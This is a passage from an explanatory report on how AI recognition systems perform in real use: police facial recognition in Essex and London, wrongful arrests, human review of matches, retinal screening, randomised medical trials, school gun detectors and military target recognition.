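NEC's software recognised Black women least often, while Corsight's did worst with White men and best with Black men. The laboratory found neither set of differences statistically significant. The Cambridge test showed a significant difference. According to Jennings's summary, for every 100 people in each group, the software correctly identified about ten more Black people than White people. It also identified men more often than women.

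The two Corsight results are closer than they look, although news reports presented them as contradictory. In the laboratory's test, the hit rate was 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for White volunteers. The standard error of that difference is about two percentage points, so the true difference could be from slightly below zero to about seven points. The gap between Black men and White men was larger, at almost eight points, or about three standard errors. That would be strong evidence of a real difference if the laboratory had planned only this comparison, but these were the highest and lowest of six groups, and a large gap between the extremes is more likely to occur by chance.

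The same difference in scores also changes the hit rate more when that rate is near 50%. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and one group's true matches score a quarter of a standard deviation higher than another's. The first group's hit rate is then 60% when the second's is 50%, but only 92% when the second's is 88%. A single difference in how Corsight's software scores Black and White faces could therefore produce both the ten-point gap in Chelmsford and the three-point gap in the laboratory's test.

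Part of the difference the laboratory found may be due to attendance, since more Black volunteers came on 28 July, when Corsight's hit rate was highest. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause of the Cambridge result. This is conjecture, since neither test examined Corsight's training data.

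Because a hit can lead to an arrest, higher accuracy for one group can harm that group. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. A Black offender would then face a higher risk of arrest than a White offender on the same watchlist. The police would also miss more of the White people they were looking for, including any missing people on the list.

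The Essex accounts of the Cambridge result are too reassuring about false alerts. Jennings writes that there was no disparity in incorrect identifications, and Essex Police say that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. However, Wilding and Booth quote the Cambridge report's finding that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each misidentified person had a one in four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

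Six people are weak evidence by themselves, but the laboratory found the same pattern when it lowered the threshold enough to produce more false alerts. At a threshold of 40, with 180,000 images on the list, Corsight's false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women, 4.3% for Asian women, 3.1% for Black men, 2.0% for Asian men, and below 0.4% for White people of both sexes. At a threshold of 55, only three people set off false alerts, so the lack of a significant difference there is open to the objection Fussey made about the NEC test.

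### Essex's choice of threshold

Before either Corsight test, Essex Police had relied on results for another company's product. According to an earlier impact assessment, the force would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to make false alert rates equitable. Biometric Update reported that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. That test could not show which threshold would be equitable for Corsight's software, which scores matches on a different scale. On the 2022 video, a threshold of 0.60 produced 10 to 12 false alerts with NEC's software, while a threshold of 60 produced two with Corsight's.

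*Essex Police did not conduct "detailed" testing of facial recognition* (May 2025), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, criticised Essex Police for not having done "formal or detailed" testing of its own. Jennings describes a two-day acceptance test in July 2024 with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, which produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45. The force then chose 55 to be more cautious. The test could have revealed a badly faulty system, but it was probably too small to measure an error rate near 1 in 1,000, let alone compare that rate between groups.

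The force stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. Its documents give two reasons for the pause: three false alerts in the preceding nine days and the Cambridge results. Jennings mentions both, while the force's summary mentions only the Cambridge results. Both reasons may be true. The force probably had the Cambridge report by August, because the laboratory's results arrived three months after that report and the ethics committee discussed both on 20 November.

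Essex Police said the Cambridge researchers had suggested a threshold below 55. The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, who based his advice on the laboratory's results. He advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the hit rate by 1.7 points, but he thought this was not necessarily worth a 0.23-point rise in false alerts. The force kept the threshold at 55.

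The increase of 0.23 points matches the laboratory's results for a list of 180,000 images, but Essex's lists average about 2,000. On a list that short, the increase would be about 0.0026 points, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people who pass. The benefit may also be larger than 1.7 points if scores in Essex are as low as the Southend replay suggests. By the laboratory's criteria, Corsight's software is equitable on a list of 1,800 images even at 45, because the expected false alert rate for Black women is only about 1 in 2,000.

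A threshold of 55 may still be the right setting. Wanted people are rare, so even a small rise in the false alert rate can add more wrong alerts than correct ones, and the force may reasonably prefer to miss some wanted people rather than stop more innocent ones. But although the force says that it did not favour either report, it followed advice on the threshold based on the laboratory's test instead of the Cambridge suggestion. At the laboratory's 89% hit rate, there are few misses left for a lower threshold to prevent, but at a hit rate of 50.7%, keeping 55 could mean missing many more people whom a lower threshold would catch.

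A higher threshold would not have prevented every false alert. One of the three in August 2025 scored 75, because the reference photograph was a side view of a missing child who looked very similar to the person the officers stopped. The force therefore also set the system to reject reference photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, and to search for a face in the live video only once it reaches 60 pixels instead of 50.

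These changes should reduce false alerts from poor images, but the second could also cause misses, because the system will now ignore anyone whose face never reaches 60 pixels. In Cardiff, the laboratory had restored NEC's hit rate partly by accepting smaller faces. Corsight has also changed its algorithm to reduce the difference in hit rates between groups. Deployments resumed in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The Cambridge trial took place before these changes, and the force dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, so neither the 89% nor the 50.7% measures the system now in use.

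## Records and incidents from systems in use

Police forces that use live facial recognition keep a log of each deployment, with the number of faces the cameras saw, the alerts, and how officers responded. These logs cover millions of people who never volunteered for a test, so they can measure false alerts that are too rare for a trial to count. But every entry starts with an alert, so the logs leave out anyone the system failed to recognize.

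### False alerts in police logs

Jennings gives Essex's totals for the year before the force paused its deployments in August 2025. In 76 deployments, the cameras scanned 2,586,230 faces and produced 350 "positive alerts" and 4 false alerts. The deployments led to 120 arrests. About 1.1% of the alerts were wrong, whether or not the 350 include the four false ones.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has a row for each of 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. The rows add up to about 2,880 alerts, 17 of them false, from roughly 4.6 million faces. The force's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025. For that year, Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 10 false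 alerts.

By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and received a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Log | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, August 2024 to August 2025 | 2.6 million | 350 | 4 | 1.1% | 650,000 |
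| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 300,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.6 million | 2,880 | 17 | 0.6% | 270,000 |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 330,000 |

All four logs show far fewer false alerts than the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, a trial would need about two million passes without a false alert to show a rate as low as Essex's. The face counts are only estimates, however, and can exceed the number of people if the software loses track of someone and counts them again.

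The transport police had about as many false alerts per face as the Metropolitan Police but no correct ones, while the Metropolitan Police had about one correct alert for every 1,600 faces. As a result, all of the transport police's alerts were wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the Metropolitan Police's. Few people on the transport police's watchlist may have used the stations, or the cameras may have missed those who did. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000 without leading directly to an arrest.

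Arrests are a poor measure of accuracy. Fewer than half of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest, but watchlists also include people whom officers only want to check, such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions. A correct alert about someone who is obeying those conditions ends without an arrest.

### The 2019 dispute over London's trials

In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then at the University of Essex, reported on six of the Metropolitan Police's early facial recognition trials. They counted eight correct matches out of 42, an error rate of 81%. The police calculated an error rate of 0.1% by dividing the mistakes by all the faces the system had processed, according to Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

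Both calculations can be right. If 34 wrong matches made up 0.1% of the faces, the cameras processed about 34,000. An officer needs the 81% figure to decide how far to trust an alert, and a passer-by needs the 0.1% figure to judge the risk of a false alert.

The 81% also includes some matches that nobody resolved. In Fussey and Murray's report, police staff rejected 16 of the 42 matches after looking at the pictures. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 8 were the right person and 14 were not. If the staff were right about the 16 and the four lost in the crowd were all correct matches, 71% of the 42 matches were wrong.

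The share of alerts that were wrong fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. The software has improved, but watchlists have also grown, from between 2,000 and 4,000 images in the trials of 2016 to 2019 to about 18,000 now. A longer list makes false alerts more likely, but it also includes more of the people who walk past. The fall therefore doesn't show how much the software improved.

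### Missed people and unchecked alerts

The Metropolitan Police's log has no column for people on the watchlist who passed without an alert. In Essex, 350 correct alerts could correspond to very different numbers of misses. If the system found 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test, about 393 walked past and it missed 43. If it found 50.7%, as in the Cambridge trial, about 690 walked past and it missed 340.

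Results since Essex restarted in April 2026 are also hard to interpret. Biometric Update, citing a company announcement, reports 173 alerts, none of them false, from 353,000 faces in 22 deployments. But if 1.1% of alerts were still wrong, 173 alerts would include no false ones about 14% of the time. Officers intervened after only 143 of the alerts, so they could not have confirmed the other 30 in person.

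After the restart, alerts rose from about one in 7,400 faces to one in 2,000. The revised algorithm may be finding more wanted people, or the force may have chosen better places or longer watchlists. The new minimum face size could also have reduced the number of faces the system counts. It is impossible to tell from the log whether the hit rate improved, but a seeded trial could measure this.

Some false alerts may also go unnoticed. The College of Policing's *Terminology* calls a true alert "confirmed" only when officers have engaged the person and established that they are the one in the watchlist picture. The 2026 London log lists about 50 unconfirmed true alerts but no unconfirmed false ones. When officers did not establish who someone was, the force apparently always recorded the alert as true. The log also leaves 13 alerts unclassified, including all seven from one deployment in Bromley.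 Even if every unconfirmed or unclassified alert was wrong, the share of false alerts would still be below 3%.

The log also contains arithmetic mistakes. It lists a false alert rate of 0.00008% for a deployment in Uxbridge that had one false alert among 12,308 faces. The correct rate is 0.008%, a hundred times higher.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reported that eight of the ten people wrongly picked out in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, eight out of ten would be a significant excess unless about half or more of the passers-by were Black. Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, but their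 share of the people near the cameras may have been much higher.

A log is more useful when the force investigates each error. Essex traced its first false alert, in October 2024, to a thumbnail that staff had uploaded instead of the full photograph. It had the software reconfigured to reject such images and said this would prevent a repeat. Ten months later, the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte picture that it should have rejected, and produced another false alert. A third false alert involved a 9-kilobyte picture and a score of 55.19, just above the threshold of 55. At least two of the four errors therefore began with a poor reference image. The National Physical Laboratory's test used good reference photographs, so it was unlikely to reveal this fault.

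Arrest counts also understate how a false alert can affect someone. The Metropolitan Police say that no false alert has led to an arrest, and that officers spoke to six of the ten people for under five minutes and did not stop the other four. But after a false alert near London Bridge in February 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, according to South West Londoner. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

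### Wrongful arrests after retrospective searches

Officers at a live deployment can usually question the person on the spot. A retrospective search may lead police to arrest a suspect in another city weeks after the crime. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the software used in Britain lists the photographs in the Police National Database that look most like the probe image, an operator checks the matches, and investigators receive the result.

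In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that Thames Valley Police had used software that matched him with security-camera footage. Choudhury said the footage showed a noticeably younger man and that the only similarity was the curly hair. Police held him for almost ten hours.

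People had a chance to catch the mistake before Choudhury was arrested. Thames Valley Police said that human visual assessment also contributed to the decision to arrest him, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). Yet the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing* reports his claim that, while he was in custody, officers laughed at how little he resembled the suspect. If he is right, the assessment before the arrest missed a difference that officers easily saw afterwards. Checking where he was on the day of the burglary could also have cleared him. The force apologised.

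The size of the database makes such errors more likely. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against 19 million photographs, according to Eastern Eye. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same company's software with about 180,000 photographs and found a false alert rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80. If comparisons are independent, a database 105 times as large would return someone in about 94% of searches for people who are not in it. At a threshold of 0.85, it would do so in about 19%. These rates apply only to searches that use a threshold, and they may be lower when the search image is blurred.

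In an early US case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The search image was a dim still of a man in a baseball cap. According to a 2024 New York Times account, the face recognition software returned 243 photographs, and an old driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth. The person who ran the search judged it the best match. A detective then showed it with five others to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours without having checked where he was at the time of the theft.

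Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after facial recognition software matched a still from a petrol station with her 2015 police photograph and the victim of a carjacking picked out the same photograph. Police could have used her more recent driving licence picture. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when they arrested her, about two weeks after the crime, and nobody had described the woman in the video as pregnant.

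A New York case from 2025 shows that a written warning may not prevent a wrongful arrest. Police searched with a grainy still of a man who had exposed himself to a woman, and the software returned six candidates, including Trevis Williams. The search report included a warning that the result was not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed the woman a set of photographs that included Williams's, and she identified him. She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighing 160 pounds, but Williams was 6 feet 2 and weighed 230. His phone's location data also placed him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in custody before the case collapsed, the New York Times reported that August.

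In all three American cases, police treated a photo identification as separate evidence, although the software had helped choose the face. If one person in a million looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness, a database of 19 million people contains about 19 such people, and a search is likely to rank them at the top. The witness's choice then mostly repeats the software's finding that the two faces look alike. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on the basis of a face search followed directly by a photo line-up.

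In November 2026, British police inspectors found problems with how police used retrospective facial recognition. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some users uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action.

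The individual cases show that a poor probe image, a lookalike and a weak human check can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, but not how often this happens. Most cases became public because the person had a strong alibi, a lawyer or a journalist's attention. Someone the police release quickly may never learn that software suggested their name, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may not appear in any count of errors.

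CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 291,341 searches by British police, but dividing the known wrongful arrests by that number would almost certainly give too low a rate. Many searches also produce no suspect, so the risk to a person police investigate must be higher than the risk per search. To estimate these risks, someone would have to draw a random sample of searches, trace what police did with each result, and establish independently whether the suspects were the right people.

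### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to alert staff to people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In a complaint filed in December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, leading staff to follow customers, search them or tell them to leave. In one case, the commission said, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

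The commission traced many of these errors to the watchlist. Rite Aid had enrolled tens of thousands of images, many of them poor, from security cameras, employees' phones and news reports. Over five days, one person's entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Laboratory results would predict such a cluster when both the probe and the reference image are poor. The Metropolitan Police's watchlist, by contrast, consists mainly of custody photographs. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that images from security cameras are not accurate enough to use.

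According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it and did not track how often its alerts were wrong. A basic log would probably have shown that the 900 alerts were unreliable, since one person could hardly have visited so many distant stores in a week. The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. No court tested the evidence, so this is still only the regulator's account, but the regulator had access to the company's internal records.

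### How well people check a match

Police often say that a person, not the software, makes the final decision. Tests of algorithms leave out that person's errors. In 2015 David White and colleagues measured this kind of error in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using software that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants compared a photograph of a face with candidates the software had picked from a large database and decided whether any of them was the same person.

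Students reviewing the software's candidate lists got more than half of the decisions about adults wrong, and more than 60% of those about children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better but still made many mistakes. If the software lists the right person in 99% of searches and the reviewer then recognises that person half the time, the software and reviewer together find the right person in about 50% of searches.

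The reviewer's task is hard because the software removes the easy comparisons and shows only the faces that most resemble the probe. These faces were also from passport photographs, whereas faces in security-camera stills are often smaller. Smaller faces made people less accurate in Merino and colleagues' experiment.

Training and time can help people compare faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested people and algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured the chance that a person or algorithm would rate a randomly chosen pair showing the same person as more similar than a pair showing different people, which is 0.5 for guessing. The median was 0.93 for forensic facial examiners and 0.68 for students, while the best algorithm scored 0.96. Working conditions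 may explain part of the gap between examiners and students, since examiners had up to three months and their own tools, whereas students had 30 seconds for each pair.

In one study, combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than either alone. But the examiners had not seen the algorithm's answers. A police reviewer usually knows that the software has suggested a match, which can affect the decision.

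Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann tested this effect in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). They showed people pairs of face pictures labelled on screen as the same person or different people. Most labels were correct, but people made more mistakes when a label was wrong.

A 2020 experiment by John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin helps to explain why. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were, some after being told what a computer or another person had supposedly decided. The earlier decision moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but the decision changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match. A reviewer who expects a match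 will therefore accept more candidates, both correct and wrong.

Police officers might be more careful than the volunteers in these experiments, whose decisions could not send anyone to jail. The little evidence from live use suggests that officers and staff catch some false matches but not all. In the trials that Fussey and Murray studied, staff rejected 16 matches after looking only at the pictures, but accepted at least 14 that turned out to be wrong. If all 16 rejections were correct, the check removed about half of the known errors. In the year to September 2025, officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly picked out, though they may have lost some of them in the crowd.

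## Evidence from clinics, weapon detectors and military targeting

Software that reads medical scans, spots guns on school cameras or picks out military targets also has to work on images worse than those in its tests. A clinic can refuse a bad photograph and send the patient to a specialist, but if a school's system fails to detect a gun in a bad image, it raises no alarm.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

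Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to read them. Google Health developed software that could read a photograph in under ten minutes.

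Google's software for classifying diabetic retinopathy was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the software on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's own screening programme, but all of them were gradable, meaning clear enough to read.

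Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used the software at 11 Thai clinics. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. A later review in *Retinal Physician* gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand.

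Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

The 90% figure describes how well the software read the photographs it accepted, so these problems don't contradict it. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the software's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites. The software identified 91.4% of patients whose sight was at risk, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, and raised about as many false alarms as they did. However, the sites referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients, some for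 disease and others for poor eyesight or ungradable photographs.

The share of ungradable photographs also depends on who takes them. In a study described by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of photographs were ungradable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics with a trained photographer.

### Eye software in wider use

Medical researchers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and the share of healthy people whom the software correctly clears "specificity". In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated both measures for Google's software after it had screened 600,000 patients. They drew a random sample of about 1% of patients from 45 sites and had American ophthalmologists grade the photographs.

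Among the 3,941 patients with gradable photographs, the software's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It classed the few severe cases it missed as moderate and still referred them, so these errors did no harm. Only 3.7% of these patients had severe disease, so about half of the software's alerts for severe disease were wrong.

Another 596 patients, 13% of the sample, had no gradable photograph. If severe disease was as common among them as among the other patients, about 22 had it. The programme would find all 22 if they all saw a specialist. If none did, it would find 146 of about 168 severe cases, or 87%.

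Patients often don't follow up a referral. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues tried to trace 64 people whom a health centre in Punjab had referred. They reached 28, of whom nine had seen an ophthalmologist. Those who hadn't gone most often gave the harvest as their reason.

Duggal and colleagues also found software that refused too few images. Human graders could not read the photographs of 50 of the 686 eyes imaged at the centre, 21 of them because of cataracts. The software accepted 46 of those 50. A low refusal rate may therefore mean that the software is giving unreliable results for photographs that human graders cannot read.

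The paper reports that this software's sensitivity for any retinopathy rose from 68% in an earlier test to 99.6% at the health centre, while its specificity fell from 96% to 64.7%. The paper's counts suggest that the two later figures are swapped. The graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the software in only 124, which is impossible with a sensitivity of 99.6%. With the figures swapped, the software made about 122 correct detections and two false alarms, for a total of 124. It therefore still missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy, even after its developer had retrained it.

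The closest medical match to a NIST vendor test is a London study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025). Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies to submit software, and eight accepted. The researchers ran all eight products on photographs from 202,886 screening visits and hid the human grades from the companies. If a product could not assess an image, they counted the result as positive, because a person would then have to look at the image. Companies therefore could not improve their scores by refusing difficult images.

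Sensitivity for disease that needed a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Products wrongly flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of patients with no visible retinopathy, so the worst would save human graders little work. Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that performance was equitable across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. That is true of sensitivity for the more serious disease, but one product's false positive rate differed by 44 percentage points between groups.

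These photographs may also have been easier to read than those from Thailand or Punjab, because staff in London use eye drops to widen the pupils. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a similar comparison of four products on images from Tanzania, and notes that studies naming the products are still uncommon.

### Randomised trials

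A correct reading helps a patient only if it changes the patient's care. Researchers measure this by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the software and comparing the results.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

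The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the screening itself found nothing. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The 18% figure is just inside the 20% increase that the trial's design allowed. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with the software, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

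This is strong evidence for one product in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pooled accuracy data from many studies. On average, software had about an 89% chance of scoring a randomly chosen scan with cancer above a randomly chosen scan without it. But the predicted range for a new setting is 73% to 96%, so the review recommends that each screening programme test the software locally.

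A British trial of chest X-rays had a less favourable result. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays from five hospital trusts. The software read all of them but moved suspicious ones to the front of the radiologists' queue only on randomly chosen days.

On those days the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, stayed at 53 days, and patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed significantly sooner, probably because the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the earlier reports. An accuracy test on stored X-rays could not have predicted how the earlier reports would affect waits for scans and diagnoses.

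The software picked up some cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Of the 558 patients who later received a lung cancer diagnosis, 53 had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal and the radiologist marked as normal. These patients were diagnosed after a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were marked as abnormal by both. But the software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended action in 4,994, or 19%. The paper reports 23.9%, which appears to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

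### Gun detectors in American schools

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate and wounded another at Antioch High School in suburban Nashville. The school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert, software that scans security-camera video for guns, but it raised no alarm. Musa (2025) reported for CNN that district officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras, while the company's chief executive said the gun was not visible. The chief executive told Gizmodo that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system".

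That defence separates capture from detection, two of the stages that determine a watchlist camera's hit rate. If no camera had a usable view of the gun, the detection software did not fail. But a school needs to know how often the whole installation will detect a gunman, and a vendor's score for visible guns leaves out cases like this one.

A survivor has sued Omnilert. The company blames the district's choice of cameras, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. It also points out that the same camera raised an alert when police drew their guns after the shooting. That alert shows that the software was running, but not that it could have detected the gunman's weapon at his distance and angle. The district has since added the software to more cameras.

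The farther a pistol is from a camera, the fewer pixels it occupies in the picture. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees. At a distance of 5 metres, the picture spans 10 metres, so a 20-centimetre pistol seen from the side is about 38 pixels long. At 20 metres, it is about 10 pixels long. It looks shorter still if it points towards the camera, and a hand or coat may hide part of it.

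In October 2025 the same company's software raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police drew their guns on a student, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps. CNN reported that he told a local television station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* gives the school system's timeline. The software raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled it within two minutes. The principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. That officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. A test of the software and its reviewers together would have counted this alert as a success, because the reviewers correctly rejected it.

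A company spokesperson blamed the alert on the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The state's inspector general for education attributed it to Allen's hand movement instead. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general found no bias in the system and called for more staff training. But an inquiry into one alert can't rule out bias, because that requires comparing false alarm rates across different groups of students.

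Even a very low false alarm rate can produce many alerts in a large school system. Baltimore County's software monitors more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced one false alarm every ten years, staff would review about 700 a year, or nearly two a day. Real guns are so rare that almost all alerts would be false, and reviewers might come to expect false alarms.

There is little public evidence on how accurate these products are. No open programme like NIST's tests competing gun detectors on the same hidden video, and the Nashville and Baltimore County cases do not provide an error rate. Vendors warn that schools also need human reviewers and other security measures, according to News From The States.

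In the clearest regulatory action, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in November 2024 that Evolv, which sells walk-through scanners, had misled customers about how reliably its product detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case is a reason to ask any vendor for test data, but it involved a different kind of sensor, so it provides no evidence about how cameras perform at a distance.

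### Military targets from a new angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of experimental target-recognition software. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that developers had trained the software to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. Testers then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied a success rate of 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

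An operator who trusted those scores would expect one in ten answers to be wrong, but three in four were. Methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence would have failed here, as they did on several of the shifted datasets in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

The public accounts don't give the number of images or define accuracy, so 25% could mean that the software found a quarter of the missiles or that a quarter of the objects it reported were missiles. The first would leave threats undetected, and the second could lead to attacks on the wrong objects. The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show how much of the drop each caused.

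Figures for a system in use are similarly sparse. Maven is the US military's system for finding objects in images and other data. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The article gives no matching figure for analysts, so the size of the human advantage in those conditions is unknown. The software may also have improved since then.

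The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required realistic operational testing, and new tests after significant changes to a system. It also required weapons to stop or request operator input if they could not stay within the commander's limits. This safeguard would work poorly if it relied on a confidence score that stayed at 90% when the software was wrong.

In a 2023 report on the Air Force, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that use AI. They recommended testing throughout a system's life and preparing for deliberate attacks on the software. An enemy has good reason to hide or disguise targets, so a test without such deception would overstate how well the software works in war.

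"Target vetting", a human check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation of US strikes on Iran. It is unclear whether commanders used it before those strikes. The military had missed a note identifying one target as a school, so the known error was in handling records and is not evidence of faulty image recognition.

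### How testing compares across the fields

| | Watchlist camera | Medical screening | School gun detector | Military target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How testers learn the truth | Volunteers' known identities, or identity checks after an alert | Specialists' grades and later diagnoses | Staged guns, or a person's review of the video | Known objects in trials, but often no reliable check in combat |
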